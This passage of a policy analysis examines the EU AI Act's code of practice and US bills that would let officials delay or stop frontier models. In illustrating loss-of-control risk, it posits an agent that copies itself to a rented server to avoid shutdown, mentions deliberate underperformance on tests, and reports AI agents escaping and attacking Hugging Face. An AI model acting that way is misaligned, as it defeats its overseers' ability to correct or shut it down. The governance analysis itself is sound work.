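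The EU definition is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk because it sets no casualty threshold and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. It could include a gradual surrender of control to AI systems, which SB 53 does not cover. But developers cannot tell from the definition how severe a harm must be to qualify.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This test is relative, so a model that could help a terrorist in 2026 might no longer meet it in 2029, even though it would be just as dangerous. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text, reduces this problem by setting a fixed threshold of 10^25 training operations and letting the Commission designate other models.

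The EU AI Act's *Article 55* then requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article doesn't specify which tests to run, who should run them or how much risk is too much.

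The researchers' warnings are easiest to recognise in the European Commission's *Recital 110*. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. This one lists biological and chemical weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It attributes these concerns to "international approaches" and doesn't mention any open letter. It also lists discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, none of which is in California's definition.

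### Who drafted the code

In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed independent chairs to draft the code, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the process. Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical ways to reduce that risk, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

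The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also names six vice-chairs. They include Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper had listed duties for frontier developers, and Marta Ziosi, who later led the Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice. A few experts therefore helped shape the rules, or the advice on them, in both Europe and the United States.

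Bengio shared the drafting of the chapter with eight other people, and outsiders can't tell which sentences are his. He had signed the extinction statement, and the chapter describes loss of control in terms from alignment research, such as "self-replication", "deception" and "power-seeking behaviour". But the recital had already mentioned alignment and self-replication before his appointment, so the chapter's wording doesn't show that he wrote his warning into European law.

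The Trump administration urged the EU in April 2025 to abandon the code, and the technology industry wanted deadlines postponed automatically if guidance was late, according to LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025), citing *Politico*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was willing to consider postponing some parts of the Act. But the duties for models began on schedule on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the final code appeared.

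### Loss of control, step by step

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Suppose a developer that has signed the code is preparing an agent for long programming jobs. The developer must first have a safety framework that divides the risk of losing control into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. In this invented case, a model enters the top tier if it can copy its own weights out of a simulated data centre in at least 10 of 20 attempts. The developer must also estimate in the framework when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

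The developer then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In one, the agent discovers that it will be switched off before it finishes a job, so it copies itself to a rented server and carries on.

The developer next analyses the risk by collecting outside information, such as records of past incidents, and testing the model. Testers must try hard enough to bring out the model's full abilities, and must reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. Some tests must be open-ended so they can reveal behaviour nobody thought to look for. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, a step California's law does not require. Under the code, the estimate can be in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", so the developer need not produce a percentage that nobody could check.

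Suppose the model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, which puts it below the top tier. The code still requires the developer to include a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed and for later improvements. If the developer's past tests found only three quarters of what its models later proved able to do, the true figure may be nearer 11 (8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 10.7), which would put the model in the top tier.

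If the developer decides that the risk is unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. It could restrict the agent's network access, monitor its reasoning or build a stronger sandbox. It must then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a loop that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The rule covers further development and use as well as release, so in principle it could have stopped a dangerous test inside a company.

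The developer still chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, just as a company in California chooses its own thresholds. In Europe, however, an official can read the reasoning. By the day of release, the developer normally has to give an unredacted report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing these rules, though the public may get only a summary. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering results.

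The chapter's security rules count AI models that try to copy their own weights as "insider threats," alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and require developers to use sandboxes against such models. Developers must also, at a minimum, protect against an outside team roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, a budget that a foreign intelligence service could easily exceed.

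### Outside evaluators

The code requires signatories to use outside testers, whom Article 55 doesn't mention, as well as their own staff. The outside testers must be financially independent of the developer and have enough access to the model, which may include a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without their permission. This should keep the questions out of the training data for its next model, although the evaluators have to trust the developer to comply. After release, the developer must normally give other independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate if they publish bad results, and it may delay publication by more than 30 business days only in unusual cases.

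Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these evaluators test the model itself. An evaluator could find that the agent escapes in 14 of 20 attempts even though the developer followed every procedure.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days can be enough of a search. The second exception could matter a great deal for loss of control, because few organisations know how to test for it. A developer that relies on this exception must count the missing evaluation as an extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

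### Reporting an incident

The code turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model helped to cause | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
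| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report must include the root cause, the model outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, whereas California requires only a short statement.

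If the programming agent copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody, its developer would have to report it within five days. In California, the developer would have to report this only if it met SB 53's narrow test for deception.

The cyberattack on Hugging Face shows how much this could matter. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was no longer experimental. OpenAI disclosed its models' part on 21 July 2026, so the code required a first report on the cyberattack by 26 July at the latest, whether or not OpenAI's agents had deceived anyone. The AI Office treats such reports as confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI sent one.

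### What signing changes

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, leaving out the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Meta's refusal to sign did not release it from Article 55. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A developer that submitted only the framework it had written for California's SB 53 would probably fall short, because that law doesn't cover risks such as large-scale manipulation of voters.

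A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard replaces it. Following such a standard will create a legal presumption that the developer complies, but following the code does not. Samwald and colleagues warn that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company that signs it and carries out every step badly could still break the law.

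Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### How the Commission enforces the rules

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. This has probably helped, because by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). The duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

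Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require access to the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict or withdraw the model.

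The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but hasn't been classified. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it could use one to bring a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold under the rules for systemic risk. No official in California can extend the state's rules to such a model.

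Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain about that developer to the European Commission, through a channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may notice failures that officials would miss, but they depend on the developer they would be complaining about.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion, while SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model.

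The drafting of Article 93 of the AI Act leaves a gap. It lets the Commission ask a developer for measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation and legal representatives, but doesn't mention Article 55, which requires safety tests. The Commission can ask for action against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If a developer skipped its safety tests and nobody had yet found a danger, the Commission could fine the developer but might struggle to order it to run the tests.

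In the first known use of these powers, the Commission sent questions to AI companies. Virkkunen said it had questioned roughly ten companies with the most advanced models about safety, and roughly twenty about copyright and training data, TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should work, which suggests that it wants more than the companies' own test results.

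### Does the Act suffice for rogue AI?

In August 2026 Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considers loss of human control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). On 9 October she told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. Four days later the scientists published their letter calling for an international regulator, and CNA reported her claim alongside their letter.

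The written rules support her case. The Act and the code together explicitly cover loss of control, require a developer to stop if the risk is unacceptable, and require it to report a model's escape within days, while no American statute does all three.

The Act is weakest on models that never leave the company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. Article 55 does cover risks from development, so a developer that plans to sell a model has to consider what might go wrong while building it. But Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that tools meant only for internal use remain largely outside any formal regime.

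The Commission has narrowed this gap somewhat. According to its *General FAQ*, the rules can apply to a model that a company uses for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. The rules would probably cover a customer service model, but they might not cover a model that only helps its developer design the next one, which is the kind of work that worried the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". California goes further here, with its confidential summaries on internal use.

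The EU rules also lack much of what the scientists asked for. The code requires sandboxes but largely lets the developer decide how strong they are, and the public doesn't see the incident reports. An EU law cannot replace an international body, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a hospital in Lyon even if its developer sells nothing in Europe.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a year of legal duties did not prevent a serious escape at a company that had signed the code. But the attack happened about three weeks before the Commission could enforce those duties, so it is not a fair test of enforcement.

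Virkkunen sounded less confident in her remarks to reporters than in her claim. She said that competition might push companies to release products without enough testing, that some developers had been unable to control their own services, and that advanced models were becoming harder to assess. If she is right, the Act's success depends on whether the AI Office can tell when a company's safety assessment is bad.

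### Does the code go too far?

When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The code does go beyond the Act in some respects. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model but not to hire outside evaluators, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches as a separate category.

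Defenders can fairly reply that somebody has to turn "state of the art" into actual tests, and that a company that dislikes the experts' version can propose another. But the Commission judges whether the alternative is adequate, and it has already endorsed the code, so a company that offers much less takes a considerable risk. The guidance on outside evaluation that accompanied the Commission's questions also suggests that practices from the code may become the norm for companies that never signed it.

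The code's supporters wanted it to change the whole industry. Two days after the code appeared, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would probably make company practices safer.

Bareis and colleagues make a different criticism. They cite Bengio's appointment as an example of warnings about existential risk gaining influence over policy. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold claims with little support, many comparisons between machines and human minds, and little discussion of the power of large technology companies. They also argue that such speculation distracts regulators from present harms.

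Their review is good evidence about the academic literature they searched, but much weaker evidence against the code. They excluded work that had not been peer reviewed, including many experiments by AI researchers, and they searched in September 2024, before most of the tests and incidents that now support the concern. Three of the code's four compulsory risks also don't require a model to pursue goals of its own, because a person can use a model that follows instructions to make a weapon, attack a network or manipulate voters.

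The objection is stronger against what the code leaves optional. Signatories must always assess the four named risks. They must also consider discrimination, privacy and fake sexual images when they compile a longer list, but they can drop these if they decide they are not systemic risks of their model. The Act's recital lists both loss of control and discrimination without ranking them, so it was the experts who drafted the code who chose to put loss of control first.

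## Powers to delay or stop a model, and the dispute over state laws

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. No American law specifically gives officials that power, although researchers have asked for pauses, licences and bans since 2023. Several bills in Congress would do so, but none had passed by early December 2026. A federal law would also have to settle what happens to the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the two sponsors of the leading bill have not yet agreed on.

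### Why the strongest requests stall

An order to stop a model can deprive its developer of a product it spent billions on, so lawmakers want better evidence for such a power than for a duty to report. They also have to decide which official holds the power and what standard that official applies. California's SB 1047 used unreasonable risk as its standard, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

The White House has resisted compulsory rules too. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a system of clearance before release, but the executive order that the president signed on 2 June tells agencies to design a voluntary framework instead. According to MeriTalk, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits under the framework. Officials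 who found a serious danger during those 30 days could warn the developer, but the order would not let them delay the release.

Public opinion is a weaker obstacle. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But people can want more regulation and still dislike licences, so the survey is little help to a legislator choosing between the bills.

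### Licences, stop orders and bans

The proposals differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under a licensing law, a model stays off the market until the agency approves it, while a stop power lets the developer release it unless an official intervenes. A bill can also allow release if the agency has not acted by a set deadline.

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would forbid anyone to release a system trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers would have to hand over whatever the programme required, possibly including training data and model weights. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

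The bill requires developers only to participate in the programme and sets no pass mark, although Reason (2025) described it as requiring "testing and approval". A developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly in the tests. The bill could still lead to stricter rules, because the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

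The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It uses California's casualty and damage figures. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluator would have to make this comparison without agreed probabilities.

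The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but does not require the disaster to be close, so a model that might help someone release a virus two years from now could qualify. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and a court would have to decide.

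In November 2026 Trahan outlined a revised version. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, report that it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. California's definition of catastrophic risk omits this danger.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill, but they had published no text by mid-September. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wants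 developers to work with government experts.

The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, comes closer to requiring a licence. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

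Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge halt a model at the Commerce Department's request. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria for superintelligence: the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. If the ban applied only to models that met all the criteria,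 it could miss a dangerous model that lacked one of them. Requiring only one could extend the ban to existing models, since OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation in July 2026.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | The developer | Government tests, if the developer agrees to them | Up to 30 days of access | The developer may release |
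| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Nobody rules on individual models | Energy Department tests with no pass mark | No deadline for the tests | A developer that cooperates may release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order for up to 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | The model stays in use |
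| FRONTIER revision, November 2026 | Full text unreleased | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | Full text unreleased | Full text unreleased |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The government, subject to a court challenge | A judgement that the model is unsafe | No published text | The developer may release |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | The NSA | Tests for weapon and cyberattack abilities | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may release after the deadline |
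| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Depends on the court | The developer may release |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Congress, in the statute itself | A list of dangerous abilities | At once | The pause continues until a federal agency exists |

Other members of Congress have narrower plans. According to Crowell & Moring, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. A shutdown order could limit the damage but not prevent the first harm. Ro Khanna plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Two other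 bills, one from Hawley and Chris Murphy in the Senate and one from Trahan in the House, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Under these two bills, no official would have to predict which model is dangerous, but the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent if the company could not pay for the damage.

### One danger under two bills

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force. On 1 March a licensed evaluator concludes that a model already on sale poses an imminent danger of a biological attack. The bill sets these steps:

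- By 4 March, 72 hours later, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
- The Secretary has no deadline for responding. In this example the Secretary issues a provisional order on 5 March, without warning the developer because the danger is too urgent. Congress must receive a copy within three days.
- The developer has until 15 March to apply for a hearing. If it applies that day, the Secretary must decide by 14 April and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
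- The provisional order lapses on 19 April at the latest. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding.
- A final order of 16 April lasts until 15 July, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

The developer could challenge the Secretary's reasons in court only after the final order, six weeks after it had to stop, though it could argue sooner that the law itself is unconstitutional. If it ignored the provisional order for those 42 days, it could owe $10 million a day, or $420 million in total, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison.

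If the Secretary ignored the referral, the model would stay on sale. The evaluator cannot order a halt. The text penalises developers for failing to hire an evaluator or to report their response, but not for rejecting the evaluator's advice. Later regulations could, however, require some corrections.

Suppose instead that the American AI Security Act is in force and an outside evaluator finds the same danger before release. The developer submits the model and the evaluator's report to the NSA on 1 March. The agency has until 31 March, or 30 April if it takes the extension. If it recommends stronger filters by the deadline, the developer must generally add them before release. If the agency has not finished by then, the developer may release the model despite the evaluator's report.

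This deadline stops an understaffed agency from blocking models by neglect, but it also benefits developers if the agency is overwhelmed. The review is tied to release, so it would do little about a danger discovered in an unchanged model a month later. The FRONTIER Act covers that case but would not make a developer wait for a government review before release. Congress could combine a review before release with an emergency power afterwards.

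### Small incidents and large ones

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced it. In a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Republican Erin Houchin said that an advanced system had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week", and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The bill's reporting rules would have covered that attack much better than those in California's SB 53 did. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it.

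Stopping the models would have been harder. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events". Before issuing an order, the Secretary would need to conclude that the models posed a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attack fell far below both figures, so the Secretary would have had to base that conclusion on what the same agents might have done to another target.

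### Testing capacity, delay and secrecy

Each of these powers depends on people who can test models well. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new money for its programme. The FRONTIER Act relies on private evaluators, but a very large developer would not have to retain one until a year after the department licensed the first evaluator with capacity to do the work. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the duty might begin about 18 months after enactment, or never if nobody qualified. The Secretary could use the emergency power without waiting for evaluators. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, which is a good reason to involve the NSA in tests that require secret knowledge of weapons.

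Reviews also delay useful products. A developer that released a substantially modified model every two months could have one under NSA review almost all the time. If officials counted a better safety filter as a substantial modification, users would have to keep the worse filter until the review ended. An exception for security repairs would solve much of this problem.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most regulation, because a detailed report on how a model helped with a virus could help an attacker. But outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell whether an official acted because of a danger or for political reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but does not have to publish provisional ones. Customers could therefore lose access to a model for 45 days without an official explanation, though congressional committees would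 have received one.

### Who should hold the power

The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to a politician, the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. This might worry people because of the department's record on chip exports. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that the department's agents had spent months investigating an Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

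Companies could also influence the evaluators, because each very large developer chooses its own. The bill limits this risk by requiring evaluators to hold a licence, prove their independence, and send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would check every year whether evaluators remained independent.

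Another clause would bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. This would protect a company from a president who used a supposed emergency to punish it. But if the Secretary refused to act, no other federal official could restrict the model on that ground. Anthropic's proposal to involve a judge offers more protection against political misuse, but it could delay action in an emergency.

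The Constitution may limit all these powers. Reason points out that the law on free-speech protection for AI companies is still unclear. If courts treated a model's output as its developer's speech, requiring approval before release would resemble censoring speech before publication, which American courts seldom allow. A temporary order against a model that helps people make weapons would be easier to defend than a licence requirement for every model.

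The usual objection to any delay, that Chinese developers will not wait, is much weaker against a review of at most 60 days than against a pause with no fixed end. An American order cannot stop developers in China, so the United States could lose its lead during an open-ended pause. Congress can also try to slow Chinese developers by restricting chip exports, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding such restrictions to the year-end defence bill. But export controls would not stop a Chinese developer from making better use of the chips it already has.

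### Anthropic's figure of 50 casualties

California's 50-person threshold mainly determines what a company has to study and report. In Anthropic's draft, the same figure would determine when the government may block a release. That clause would not let officials block a model they expected to kill 30 people. Also, no test before release is precise enough for officials to apply such a figure exactly.

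The word "imminently" could exclude more cases than the number does. A model that gave many would-be attackers a little help might eventually cause a disaster without posing an imminent threat on any particular day.

A company spokesperson defended the draft as a whole, calling its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and saying that developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. This is a partial answer, since published tests might reveal a danger too small for a blocking order, and victims could still sue under other laws. But it does not explain why the threshold should be 50 rather than 10. The best argument for a high threshold is that blocking a product is a severe step, so officials should reserve it for harm that money could not later put right.

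### From a moratorium to a federal floor

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That November President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) notes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

Trump tried to bypass Congress with his executive order of 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. A lawsuit or a lost grant can make a state reconsider its law. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled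 on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original act.

The administration also pressured a Republican legislator in Utah. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia later said he had withdrawn the bill and would bring it back.

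In June, Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, this time in exchange for federal duties. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would help enforce the new rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group ARI, who objected that the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". A letter against the freeze was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia.

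The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause but no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still apply general laws, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance could probably continue. The clause doesn't mention emergency shutdowns, so California could argue that the clause permits the power that Newsom's panel proposed in November.

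California might argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", since it enacted them first. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. If a court agreed with the summary, the state duties would end when the federal law took effect, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. During that year, nobody could enforce the state duties or the federal ones.

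Some companies could be left with no duty to publish a framework. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years is large under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act, whose definition requires at least $1 billion in spending. California could no longer make it publish a framework, and the federal duty would not apply.

On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor" pre-emption, which would spare stricter state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. The comparison is harder if, for example, a state requires more detailed but less frequent audits. Someone would have to decide whether that law is more protective, and whether to compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole.

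Technology companies object that a floor would leave them with many different rules. Their trade group CCIA estimated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 by overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but these cover AI of every kind. Only three states have frontier laws, and those laws share most of their wording. The industry's argument would be stronger if more states passed frontier laws with conflicting definitions.

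Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC suggested a compromise at a debate on 1 December, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would settle direct conflicts between state and federal law as they usually do. Companies would get something close to a single standard, but a stricter one than many of them want.

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January they will control which bills reach a vote, lead the committees and have the power to summon company executives. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House. Congress now looks much less likely to pass a law that simply overrides SB 53.

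However, Trump can still veto any bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to end debate, so even a bill that Trump accepted would probably need four Republican votes. The election has strengthened Jung's argument from June that pre-emption requires a deal between the parties. Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, but she would lose her main Republican partner.

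LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. Like every other unfinished bill, it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

States may act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia won a seat in Utah's Senate after defeating a sitting Republican senator in the primary. If Congress remains divided, companies could face more state laws by the end of 2027 than they do now.

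### Britain's missing bill

The United Kingdom has no state laws to override and no president with a veto, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 had a large majority in the House of Commons. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for legislation, the government said it would seek to establish suitable requirements for those companies. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

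Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It has some of the expertise that American lawmakers are trying to build, and it can warn a company about a danger it finds, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. The more than 100 parliamentarians who backed ControlAI's campaign can call for a law, but the government largely controls which bills get time in the Commons.
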